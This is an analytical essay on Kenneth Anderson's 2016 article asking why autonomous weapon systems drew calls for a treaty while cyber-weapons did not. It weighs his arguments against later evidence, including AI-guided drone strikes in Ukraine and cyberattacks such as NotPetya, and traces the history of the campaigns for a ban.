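# Kenneth Anderson's "Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems—But Not Cyber-Weapons?" (2016)

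## The question Anderson asked and the assumptions he began from

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A cyber-weapon is software for disrupting or damaging an adversary's computer systems, or whatever those systems control. By the mid-2010s, diplomats were discussing a treaty on AWS but showed little interest in one on cyber-weapons. In *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems—But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (2016), Kenneth Anderson found this difference puzzling.

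Anderson, a law professor at American University in Washington, asked why there was such urgency to write a treaty about weapons he called "merely hypothetical", and no similar urgency about cyber-weapons, which states had already used and which were spreading fast. He described his answers as "provisional, not proven".

Anderson's article came out of a workshop on the law and ethics of conflict technologies, which Temple University's law school and the International Committee of the Red Cross sponsored, according to *Setting the Stage* (Hollis, 2016). The resulting issue, *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal*, Volume 30, Number 1 (Spring 2016), contains thirteen articles. At the time, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in April 2013, was calling for a preemptive ban, meaning a treaty that prohibits a weapon before anyone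 has fielded it. States had taken up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. They held informal expert meetings in Geneva in 2014 and 2015, with a third due in April 2016. The talks still had no treaty mandate in November 2026, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). These efforts did not cover cyber-weapons. Hollis notes that even the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

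### The law already in place

Anderson bases his argument on the law of armed conflict (LOAC), the international law on the conduct of war, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law. He names four principles. Military necessity permits only violence that serves a military purpose. Distinction, which he calls discrimination, requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Humanity forbids causing needless suffering. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

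Weapons also undergo a legal review before they reach the battlefield. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol but run similar reviews. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) list three grounds on which a weapon fails outright: it is indiscriminate by nature; it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, like shells filled with glass that X-rays cannot detect; or its effects cannot be controlled, like those of a released virus. Few weapons fail on any of these grounds, and the three lawyers think autonomy alone would not make a weapon fail.

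Much of the reviewers' work is therefore deciding where and how a state may lawfully use a weapon. A weapon that can recognise civilians only crudely might be lawful against submarines but unlawful in a city. Reviews sometimes stop a weapon altogether. In their 2013 essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman write that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, various cyber tools later.

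### Which weapons count

Anderson begins by limiting his subject to weapons that "undertake to target", meaning those with artificial intelligence (AI) that picks out a target and starts to engage it. This excludes landmines. A landmine acts on its own in a loose sense, since it can explode long after the soldier who laid it has gone, but it only reacts to whoever steps on it.

This definition shapes his account of the danger. An AWS's AI may be less capable than promised, leading planners and operators to rely on the weapon where it cannot meet LOAC's requirements. The problem with a landmine is different, since nobody can aim it. Anderson thinks everyone in the debate, including supporters of a ban, shares the worry about misplaced reliance on AWS.

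He then points to nearly autonomous systems that lawyers have already accepted. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets, and American warships carry automated defences against missiles. A human operator "on the loop" can override these systems but does not have to approve each shot. Anderson concedes that this supervision is largely nominal, since missiles move faster than people can react. American and Israeli lawyers have nevertheless reviewed such systems for years, and he sees no serious dispute about their legality in the settings they were built for. He concludes that anyone who wants a radical break with existing law must make a strong case for it.

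The Iron Dome example proves less than he needs, and it also undermines his opening question, because if Iron Dome is autonomous in practice, AWS are not hypothetical. The American definition he relies on includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, as the passage Hollis quotes from it shows. In their 2013 essay, Anderson and Waxman applied that definition and wrote that some such systems already existed, naming Iron Dome and the American Patriot and Phalanx. "Hypothetical" fits only a narrower class of weapon, one that would choose among targets with no human able to intervene, perhaps with civilians close by. (By November 2026 the Campaign's director was saying that autonomous weapons technology had reached the battlefield, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.) The record of missile defence is also weak evidence about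 weapons used among civilians. Anderson and colleagues observe that existing systems mostly fire at other machines, in air or sea environments where the risk to civilians is very small, and they call it an open question whether anyone could program a machine to judge proportionality in urban fighting.

### The moral case against a ban

Anderson's second assumption is that a total ban would be a moral mistake, because it would give up weapons that might harm fewer people. He leaves the details to his earlier papers, which argue that soldiers misjudge and overreact out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and use more force when their own lives are at risk. A machine has no emotions, and its owner can accept losing it. Faster strikes can also protect civilians, because less can change between identifying a target and hitting it. Anderson and colleagues give the example of Libya in 2011, where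 NATO asked the United States for drones because its crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians.

Anderson concludes from this that there is a duty to find out what net benefit the technology can bring, though he admits that the benefits might never arrive. The Libyan case supports him only in part. Remote human pilots controlled those drones, so the case shows the value of speed and persistence but is little evidence for removing human control. And a duty to explore the technology is a much stronger argument against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against a rule limited to, say, weapons that hunt people in towns.

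Many states instead preferred "meaningful human control", a proposed requirement that people keep real control over decisions to use force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the British organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision, brought the idea to the centre of the debate as a legal requirement covering individual attacks. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derive it from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control.

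Anderson answers that LOAC's principles judge weapons by their effects on people in war. If the new requirement adds nothing to those principles, he argues, it is redundant, and so are the flexible versions that demand more control on some battlefields than on others. If it does add something, that can only be human involvement in targeting, whatever the results. But in some setting a machine working alone might hit the right targets more reliably, and kill fewer bystanders, than a machine with a person in charge. The rule would then forbid the less harmful weapon and defeat the purpose of the law it was added to. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, state the underlying principle that the law should be neutral between a "who" and a "what" and should favour whichever does less harm.

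The second half of the dilemma is strongest where LOAC already obliges attackers to minimise harm to civilians, as the rule on precautions does. Elsewhere, a rule that forbids something LOAC now permits is simply a further restriction, as any new weapons treaty would be. LOAC also governs how people make decisions, as well as the effects of those decisions. Anderson and colleagues explain that a commander's precautions are judged by good faith and the information available at the time. A rule about human control would likewise set a standard for how people decide.

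Defenders of human dignity reject the premise altogether. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates, warns of machines with a power over life and death that only humans have held. Anderson and Waxman consider the ethicist Wendell Wallach's version of the argument the most developed. He holds that only a being with a conscience and a capacity for moral judgement may decide to kill, however accurate the machine. Anderson and Waxman grant that being killed by a machine's decision may diminish a person's dignity, but reply that dignity has to give way at some point if the machine kills fewer people. They also admit that the argument is hard to address because it ends in a principle that one either accepts or does not.

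A person who thinks some ways of killing are wrong regardless of how many people die has already accepted that this principle may lead to more deaths, so pointing that out does not refute it. But that person must still say how many more deaths would be too many. In 2017, this trade-off was still hypothetical, because by Anderson and Waxman's own account no weapon could yet assess whether a person was a civilian.

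Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, from the same journal issue, takes a middle position. She agrees that the phrase is vague. One state might read it as human approval of every action, another as a power of veto, and a third might be satisfied with the original programming. She also agrees that strict readings would backfire. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly calling off any attack. The Center for a New American Security had pointed out that most projectile weapons, going back to the thrown rock, would fail that test. A preference for control could also favour a piloted bomber over a precision-guided munition that in many cases endangers fewer people on both sides.

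Crootof disagrees with Anderson about redundancy. The existing tests for weapons are vague too. Campaigners thought anti-personnel mines inherently indiscriminate, for example, while the United States answered that mines which deactivate themselves are not. Vague terms let states agree first and work out the content through practice. Crootof would therefore add to the tests in a weapons review a bar on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control. She would treat distinction, proportionality and precautions as an "interpretative floor", which would rule out any reading of "control" that raised the risk to soldiers and civilians.

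This largely escapes the dilemma. A test at the design stage could stop a weapon before any commander had an attack to plan, so it would not merely repeat the duty of precaution. The floor removes the inconsistency. But the proposal does little to satisfy the dignity argument, because human control gives way whenever the machine is safer. Anderson and Waxman also object that the ambiguity will end in disappointment, because the US government would say its weapons already had enough human control, the Campaign would say no truly autonomous weapon could, and other governments would endorse the phrase while building such weapons in secret. In the later *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price call it a trap to habitually add a human to a decision to make up for what an algorithm cannot do.

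### Autonomy by degrees, and who answers for it

The third assumption is that autonomy comes in degrees. Anderson objects to definitions that class a weapon as either autonomous or not. He argues that they focus on the machine, although people designed it, programmed it and set the criteria for its targets, and that the real unit is the human and machine together. They also overlook how autonomy varies by function. A system might engage missiles on its own but not people, or operate alone in clear weather but not in a storm. It might steer itself to a target from a list that a human chose. Anderson draws here on David Mindell, a historian of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), Mindell argues that automation changes what people do without removing them, and that one can always find "the wrapper of human control" around an apparently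 autonomous machine.

Anderson and his co-authors argue against a ban on "full" autonomy because it would be easy to evade, since engineers who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. They are right about this practical problem, but an unclear boundary does not by itself disqualify a rule. In the same paper, they call proportionality a fundamental requirement even though they say no accepted formula settles particular cases.

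Anderson discusses accountability in terms of the people around the machine: designers, programmers, intelligence staff, commanders and operators. Critics fear that when an AWS kills unlawfully, no individual will be answerable. He replies that the same is true of any complex military organisation. Sailors who fire a missile at a point hundreds of miles away depend on the fallible work of specialists they will never meet, so responsibility is divided along with the labour. He says an AWS adds nothing truly new.

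The comparison holds for how responsibility is spread across many people, but it is weaker for the choice of target. In an army, however large, a person chooses the target, and a court can ask whether that person meant to attack civilians. Crootof describes a case in which no person makes that choice. A well-informed, well-trained operator deploys a thoroughly tested and largely predictable weapon, which then acts unexpectedly and commits what would be a serious violation of LOAC. Because nobody acted wilfully, international criminal law can hold nobody liable. She argues that requiring human control would not close this gap, though Human Rights Watch had suggested that it would. Human armies also kill civilians by accident, with no criminal to punish, so the difference is one of degree. Criminal courts can reach fewer targeting decisions as machines make more of them.

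Anderson and Waxman answer that criminal trials were never the main way of enforcing LOAC, which relies mostly on pressure and sanctions on states and armed groups as a whole. Crootof also looks beyond criminal law and proposes "war torts", under which states would compensate victims. But that would be new international law, so her proposal is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing new has happened.

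### Whether weapons review can adapt

Anderson accepts that AI raises "new and unique" questions for the law. Weapons reviewers will have to evaluate complex software, work with error rates and probabilities unfamiliar to military lawyers, and bring legal advice into the design from the start. But he argues that nobody has shown weapons review to be inherently incapable of such changes, and that it has adapted to new technology before.

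This is fair as a statement about the burden of proof, but the absence of failures means little when the hard cases have yet to come up. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that with some learning systems people may be unable to predict a decision, follow it as it happens, or reconstruct it afterwards. They answer that soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they do not understand, and need only know its limits. Yet knowing the limits depends on testing, and the same paper quotes a Red Cross report that found no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. The review process is also institutionally weak, because each state reviews its own weapons, largely in secret, and Anderson concedes with the phrase "at least those that actually perform legal weapons reviews" that some do not. American and Israeli practice shows that careful governments can adapt their reviews, but it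 offers no assurance about other governments.

Anderson had called for more action in earlier papers. In 2013 he and Waxman called a policy of "wait and see" shortsighted, because designs and legal expectations would become fixed early. A year later Anderson and colleagues proposed work on three levels at once: an eventual international instrument, published national policies, and guidance for the companies and armed forces that build and use the weapons. The instrument might require every autonomous weapon to have a human override.

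## His comparison of autonomous weapons with cyber-weapons, and how it has held up

Anderson compares autonomous weapons and cyber-weapons feature by feature before asking why they drew such different responses. He warns that the comparison will become outdated as the technology changes. He bases most of his argument on ten features.

| Feature | AWS | Cyber-weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Existence in 2016 | Still to come, apart from limited defensive systems | In use and spreading across state arsenals |
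| Distance from the operator | Possibly a continent away | Possibly a continent away |
| Physical or digital action | Direct physical force | Action on computers, with possible physical damage to what they run |
| Degree of autonomy | Varies by function | Often greater than in an AWS |
| Self-replication | None | Possible, with spread that nobody can control |
| Opacity of the software | High; learning systems may behave unpredictably | High, for the same reasons |
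| Attribution of an attack | Can be difficult | Much more difficult at present |
| Shared civilian technology | Sensors, computing and moving parts, as in self-driving cars | Civilian and military systems already overlap |
| Cost of discriminating | High, but advances may carry over to other machines | High, and the work may suit only one target |
| Industrial base | Strong military industry | A small team or even one person |

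Some of these differences depend on how careful the attacker is. Anderson thinks indiscriminate weapons will probably always be easier to build than discriminating ones, for both autonomous weapons and cyber-weapons. An attacker who wants to limit a cyberattack needs intelligence about the target system, and may still not know in advance whether the limits will hold.

He applies this point unevenly. He describes the small team that can write a cyber-weapon as, above all, one that does not care whom it hurts, but he compares its weapon with an expensive, carefully engineered AWS. An AWS built with as little care would also be cheaper, a possibility he considers only briefly, when he discusses harm.

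### From the features to "orders of magnitude"

Anderson's argument about harm begins with self-spreading code, which can reach places its makers never intended. It also travels through networks that civilians and armed forces share, so an attack can disrupt electricity, water, banking or government records in many places at once. Because such code is cheap, many states and groups can attempt these attacks. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is a physical machine that cannot copy itself and does damage only where it is present.

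Anderson concludes that the potential for serious harm is higher "by orders of magnitude" for cyber-warfare, and will probably stay so even if AWS become advanced and widespread. Taken literally, that means at least a hundredfold, but he gives no estimate of deaths or damage and no unit for comparing a blackout with a bombing. In his 2015 essay for the Hoover Institution, *Comparing the Strategic and Legal Features of Cyberwar, Drone Warfare, and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he similarly claims that a cyberattack on an electric grid might have vastly more drastic effects than nearly any physical weapon short of a nuclear blast or an electromagnetic pulse. He admits in the 2016 article that any assessment of either weapon is speculative, because AWS had not arrived and states keep their cyber-weapons secret.

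Anderson also uses different baselines for the two kinds of weapon. He accepts that an army might build AWS cheaply, field them in large numbers and cause severe harm to civilians. But he discounts this harm because an army that ignores the law can already cause as much with area bombing. He doesn't discount the harm from cyber-weapons in the same way, although an army that can hack a power station can often bomb it instead.

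### What cyberattacks have done

Stuxnet, the best-known cyber-weapon when Anderson wrote, shows that a cyber-weapon can spread widely without doing widespread damage. The code, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The security company Symantec counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, but the destructive part of the code ran only where it found the particular industrial controllers it was designed to attack.

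NotPetya fits his fears much better. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released it through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The code spread itself through shared civilian networks, as he had said such code could, and caused losses far beyond the war in which Russia used it.

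Those losses were financial. The confirmed death toll from cyberattacks is tiny by comparison. Deaths are harder to identify, partly because a cyberattack usually harms people indirectly, by disrupting a service. A month before NotPetya, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals, and health officials estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a test result, caused by the attack, had contributed to a patient's death.

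The claim about low cost is more open to dispute. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) argue that a cyber-weapon works well only once, or until defenders learn of it and repair the flaw it exploits. They write that as defences improve, an effective weapon becomes so expensive that only states or their equivalents can afford the skills to make one. Anderson's small team can still damage poorly defended targets, which include much of civilian life, but his claim is broader than that.

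AI may widen it again. Oesch and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describe an AI agent that directs specialised agents for taking software apart, mapping networks and finding weaknesses. In their simulations, attacking and defending agents took turns at training, and each side could recover from the other's improvements. Organisations that cannot pay for such defences would fall behind. Oesch and colleagues thought a single agent able to replace a skilled human was probably a decade or more away, but that estimate soon looked too slow. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Because this was espionage, it supports Anderson's view of who can attack more than his view of how much harm an attack does.

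### Who can build an autonomous weapon

Anderson expected AWS to be at least as complex and expensive as the systems he took as models, such as the American navy's Aegis system and the large Predator and Reaper drones. He thought only a few states could build them and armed groups would rarely if ever have them. The Hoover Institution essay adds that even a country that bought them would need costly infrastructure to run them. It would also need sophisticated satellite navigation, which the United States, Russia and China had but which was "another matter" for Iran and North Korea. Anderson knew anyone could buy a small drone on Amazon, and he thought it invaluable for seeing over the next hill. But he thought it differed so much from a Predator that the two perhaps needed different names.

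In *Out of the Loop*, published in the same journal issue, Brown (2016) disagreed. He wrote that AWS require no sensitive materials and little unique technology, since researchers were already developing the useful software for other purposes. Brown, a former senior legal adviser to US Cyber Command, also held that AWS already existed, citing the Super aEgis II, a South Korean machine gun that can track and fire at people without human intervention. He does not compare AWS with cyber-weapons, but if he was right about the technology, Anderson's contrast between the two is much weaker.

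The war in Ukraine has largely supported Brown's view. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that it was one of a series of drones whose targeting ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but it is widely available from resellers. The drone navigated without satellites by comparing its camera images with stored images of the terrain. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian forces attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. She writes that Russia's systems of this kind run on parts such as a single-board computer costing about $100. Some designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator.

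This is not limited to Russia and Ukraine. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that there were at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries by 2024. These are single-use aircraft that circle an area and then crash into a target. Older models targeted radars, while newer ones can target vehicles and, according to their specifications, individual people.

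Anderson was right that large military drones would remain hard to build and run, but he wrongly assumed that autonomy would arrive in machines of that kind. Still, the evidence does not refute all of his forecast. He listed Russia among the capable states, and the attacks in Ukraine do not show that armed groups can field such weapons. Cheap drones also depend on an advanced industry somewhere. Russian specialists who took apart a Bumblebee, a drone with autonomous features that Ukraine uses, found electronics "of the highest quality", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. However, a military does not need to make those electronics if it can buy them.

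### How much autonomy anyone has documented

In Zaporizhzhia, operators programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station and select its exact target there, most likely propane tanks, from what it had been trained to recognise. It hit a wall instead. The drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system, though human planners had already narrowed its choice to a single site.

The evidence is good but comes mostly from one side. Ukrainian investigators told Kramer that they had read the unencrypted computer and found code showing which objects the drone should attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other recovered drones, and Nvidia identified the product. The photographs confirm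 the hardware, but the evidence of what the software did comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage.

An earlier case involved less human direction, but the evidence is thinner. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report, which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed, of a single test two years before. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Ukraine's rules still prohibited fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Ukraine's former defence minister said the country has since tested self-targeting systems in Crimea. No deaths from those tests had been reported as of August 2026.

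Most AI in the war has a more limited role. A pilot picks the target, and software then keeps the drone locked on to it for the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by the manufacturer's count, but a flight with autonomous features is not necessarily one in which the machine selected its target. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), which stresses that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". In one operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an undated report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that true autonomy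 had not yet reached the battlefield. The Zaporizhzhia strike has made that finding out of date, at least for the choice of a final target. Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

These two incidents account for five reported deaths, three of them civilian. Anderson's claim that cyber-weapons do "orders of magnitude" more harm is fair if harm is measured in money, but the confirmed deaths from both kinds of weapon are too few to support any such ratio. Deaths from AWS may not stay few, because Russian airstrikes of all kinds have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, and cheap computers can let the drones used in such strikes select their own targets. Anderson could reply that many of those people would have died anyway, from older weapons, but then cyberattacks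 would also have to be judged by the harm they add.

### Where the two categories overlap

The table treats AWS and cyber-weapons as separate, but Anderson writes that cyber-weapons may often be the more autonomous of the two. They can adapt their behaviour and choose their own targets. Eric Messinger had already argued in a Just Security article, *Is it Possible to Ban Autonomous Weapons in Cyberwar?* (2015), that malware fits the American definition of an AWS if it finds and exploits weaknesses in an enemy network by itself.

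Messinger thought such malware would be hard to give up. Network defences already respond automatically, because attacks move too fast for people to follow. These defences would defeat an attacker who had to wait for human approval at each step, so a ban on autonomous attack would nearly amount to a ban on cyberwar, which no one expects states to accept. Campaigners would need an exception for cyberspace, and would have to explain why they would let autonomous malware kill but not autonomous drones.

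If Messinger is right about the definition, campaigners had left out digital weapons that belong to their own subject, which changes Anderson's puzzle. The demand for an exception is easier to meet, because a treaty could cover weapons that apply force to people, whether with a warhead or code that makes a machine kill. Most malware would fall outside it, since the best-documented attacks have damaged data, equipment and services. Messinger anticipated part of this answer and replied that militaries will use cyberattacks to kill people "or at least break things". But killing people and breaking things are different aims, and a treaty need not treat them alike.

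The overlap also weakens the idea that an AWS can do harm only on its own battlefield. The machines cannot copy themselves, but thousands of them can run the same software, and all would then share any fault in how it recognises targets. Brown notes that all AWS can in theory be hacked. An intruder who altered the software of a whole fleet would combine the reach of a cyberattack with the direct physical force of a drone.

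## Why campaigners and states took up autonomous weapons

Anderson believes cyber-weapons are more dangerous than AWS, so he asks why there is no "Ban Killer Apps" campaign, a coalition like the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that would seek to outlaw the use, possession, transfer and development of cyber-weapons. He rejects the answer that such a ban could never work, because a ban on AWS would face similar problems. The technology behind AWS is also entering civilian life, and a state could sign a treaty on AWS while building them in secret.

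### Proposals to restrict cyber-weapons

Before Anderson's article appeared, FIfF, a German association of computer scientists concerned with peace, was already campaigning for limits on cyber-weapons. Its campaign, Cyberpeace, asked states to give up offensive cyber operations. The campaign remained small and mostly German, and no UN forum took up its demands.

Microsoft had more influence. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which governments would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure or technology companies, to report software flaws to manufacturers instead of hoarding them, and to show restraint in developing cyber-weapons. An independent body would investigate attacks and identify the states behind them. Governments never opened negotiations on such a treaty, and only voluntary commitments followed. In 2018 more than thirty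 companies pledged not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses, and France launched the non-binding Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which dozens of states endorsed.

Anderson's premise therefore needs only a small correction. He asked why there was no "concerted push" for sweeping new law, and these efforts did not amount to one. Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in protecting its products from attack, mainly wanted rules about targets, not a ban on the weapons. By contrast, Altmann and Sauer (2016), who support limits on AWS, remark in *Speed Kills* that few issues had ever gained the arms control community's attention as quickly as AWS.

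### Anderson's hypotheses

One of Anderson's hypotheses is that states' interest in regulation depends on who can build the weapons. Many states can make cyber-weapons, so each has to consider what it would lose under a treaty. Only a handful can develop AWS, and the others may see an interest in restraining that handful. Some may want time to catch up, while others may want to check the United States as the dominant power or use the threat of new law to bargain for something else. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article for the website Lawfare, Anderson similarly expected a moratorium to attract the states with the least invested in such weapons.

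He explains Western Europe differently, suggesting that some governments there feel so secure under NATO's protection that they can adopt a position on AWS without thinking much about its consequences. They follow social movements at home, which in turn follow whatever cause the international advocacy groups have chosen. He thinks these governments might just as easily have backed a treaty on cyber-warfare, but Human Rights Watch had chosen AWS.

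Anderson also thinks it matters that cyber-weapons already existed and AWS did not. Defence ministries considering a cyber-weapons treaty have to ask what it would contain, whether anyone could enforce it, and how far it would restrict them. States already know how hard it is to tell an act of cyber-war from a crime, or to establish who attacked. Because AWS were still an abstraction, people could discuss them in sweeping principles, which favours those who want a ban. He blames misconceptions about autonomy for part of the difference in urgency.

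Earlier treaties fit poorly with the idea that states are more cautious about restricting weapons that already exist. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for generations when governments agreed to ban them in 1997, and a ban on cluster munitions followed in 2008. Familiarity with these weapons probably helped bring about the bans, because campaigners could show what the weapons had done to people. Anderson could point out that the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban. But that suggests that states resist bans on weapons they value, which they may do whether or not the weapons exist yet.

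### Which states wanted a ban

Anderson's other hypotheses can be tested by looking at which states wanted a ban on AWS. According to *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), 28 states had called for one by November 2018, and 26 of them were associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members are mostly developing countries.

That figure is lopsided, but less so than it looks. The Movement's 120 members and nearly twenty observers make up about seven in ten of the world's states, so a random selection of 28 states would have included about twenty of them. More than 100 of these members and observers had not individually called for a ban, although the Movement as a group had asked for binding rules.

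Still, the pattern favours Anderson's suggestion that states without AWS want to restrain those that could build them. The political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that many of the 28 saw AWS as a problem of global inequality and feared they would widen the military gap between advanced and less advanced countries. This is not evidence that these states wanted to catch up or to bargain. They may also have feared being attacked, a motive Anderson leaves out. Pakistan, which in 2013 became the first state to call for a ban, had by then experienced hundreds of American drone strikes. China was also among the 28, although it wanted to prohibit only the use of AWS, not their development. China is one of the few countries able to build advanced AWS, so a wish to restrain stronger powers cannot fully explain its position.

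The list fits his account of Western Europe much less well. The only two states on it from outside the Movement's circle were Austria and the Holy See, so no NATO member had called for a ban. Britain had opposed one in 2015, saying that existing law was sufficient, even though Article 36, one of the campaign's founders, was based there. Norway is even harder for Anderson to explain. It has NATO's protection and an active disarmament movement, and its government had sponsored earlier campaigns against weapons, but according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen it stood aside from the talks on AWS.

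Anderson could fairly reply that he wrote only about some West European governments, and about interest in any strict treaty, not just a ban. He notes that the Geneva expert meetings took place at Germany's invitation. Pressure from campaigners may well have made these governments willing to talk.

### Why Human Rights Watch chose this issue

Even if governments had followed Human Rights Watch, that would not explain why the organisation chose AWS. It gave its reasons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report that called for a preemptive ban. Some experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. Military officials generally said that people would keep some supervision over lethal force, but often left open the possibility that machines would one day decide alone. Human Rights Watch and its partner at Harvard Law School believed such weapons would be inconsistent with LOAC. These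 concerns do not explain why the organisation chose AWS over cyber-weapons, or why it acted in 2012 after years of lobbying by academics.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had been following those academics since 2007. In the opening of her book *'Lost' Causes* (2014), which she previewed on the blog Duck of Minerva, she writes that scholars had raised concerns about AWS since 2004 and that the major advocacy groups ignored them for more than seven years. When asked about AWS in 2009, many leading figures in disarmament organisations were bemused. They said that civilians in war zones faced far more serious threats and that nobody had yet built or deployed these weapons. "You don't need a norm for science fiction," one of them said. In the spring of 2011, AWS were still not formally on any non-governmental organisation's agenda.

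Carpenter attributes the change to gatekeeper organisations, well-connected advocacy groups whose adoption of an issue leads others to take it up. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross discussed AWS in a speech in September 2011, and Human Rights Watch published its report in November 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee. Thirty organisations attended a conference in London the following April, before the campaign's public launch.

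Carpenter's theory also holds that gatekeepers choose causes by considering their merits and fit with the gatekeepers' own mandate, as well as their effect on relations with other organisations and their connections to other issues. In a post on Duck of Minerva on the day the report came out, she noted that Human Rights Watch had narrowed the case against AWS. Earlier critics had confused AWS with remotely piloted drones, or had argued that robots would make war more likely. Human Rights Watch concentrated on protecting civilians, which fitted its mandate and was the argument most likely to interest military lawyers. Carpenter correctly predicted that AWS would move to the centre of humanitarian disarmament, the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people.

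A reader of her book preview suggested another explanation, that campaigners had time for a new cause once they had won the ban on cluster munitions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen developed a similar idea in their study of six campaigns, against landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas, and AWS. They mapped the links between organisations' websites to find the most central groups. They also interviewed campaigners and traced their careers, partly through LinkedIn and Facebook profiles.

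Seven of the eight groups on the first steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who were. These groups and leaders had spent years learning to campaign for an outright ban on humanitarian grounds, and had professional reasons to look for another weapon that suited those skills. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the new campaign, told researchers that her organisation did not do arms control: "What we do is humanitarian disarmament."

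Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also stress competition to control the issue, since whoever starts a campaign has the most say over its demands. According to Wareham, AWS first appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch in October 2011, which staff passed around for about a year "with no particular urgency". In March 2012 Article 36 was the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch began its research soon afterwards. On 17 November seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a coalition, and two days later Human Rights Watch published its report.

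Their explanation reverses Carpenter's order of events, with a small organisation moving first and a powerful one following to avoid losing influence over the issue. The dates are consistent with this, but the researchers quote nobody who says that Human Rights Watch acted because Article 36 had. The planning memo also appeared only a month after the Red Cross speech, as one would expect if Carpenter is right.

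The founding meeting is evidence for both sides. If seven organisations had already agreed to campaign together, the report cannot have persuaded them to, but Human Rights Watch may have done so by other means. Wareham writes in *Passing the Baton* that it invited a dozen activists to discuss the issue in October 2012, a month earlier than the date in the 2019 study. By her account, Human Rights Watch convened the coalition rather than joining it late. She also recalls that government officials, including serving officers, asked where the campaign had been. If she remembers correctly, some governments were interested before campaigners approached them, whereas Anderson portrays governments as merely following.

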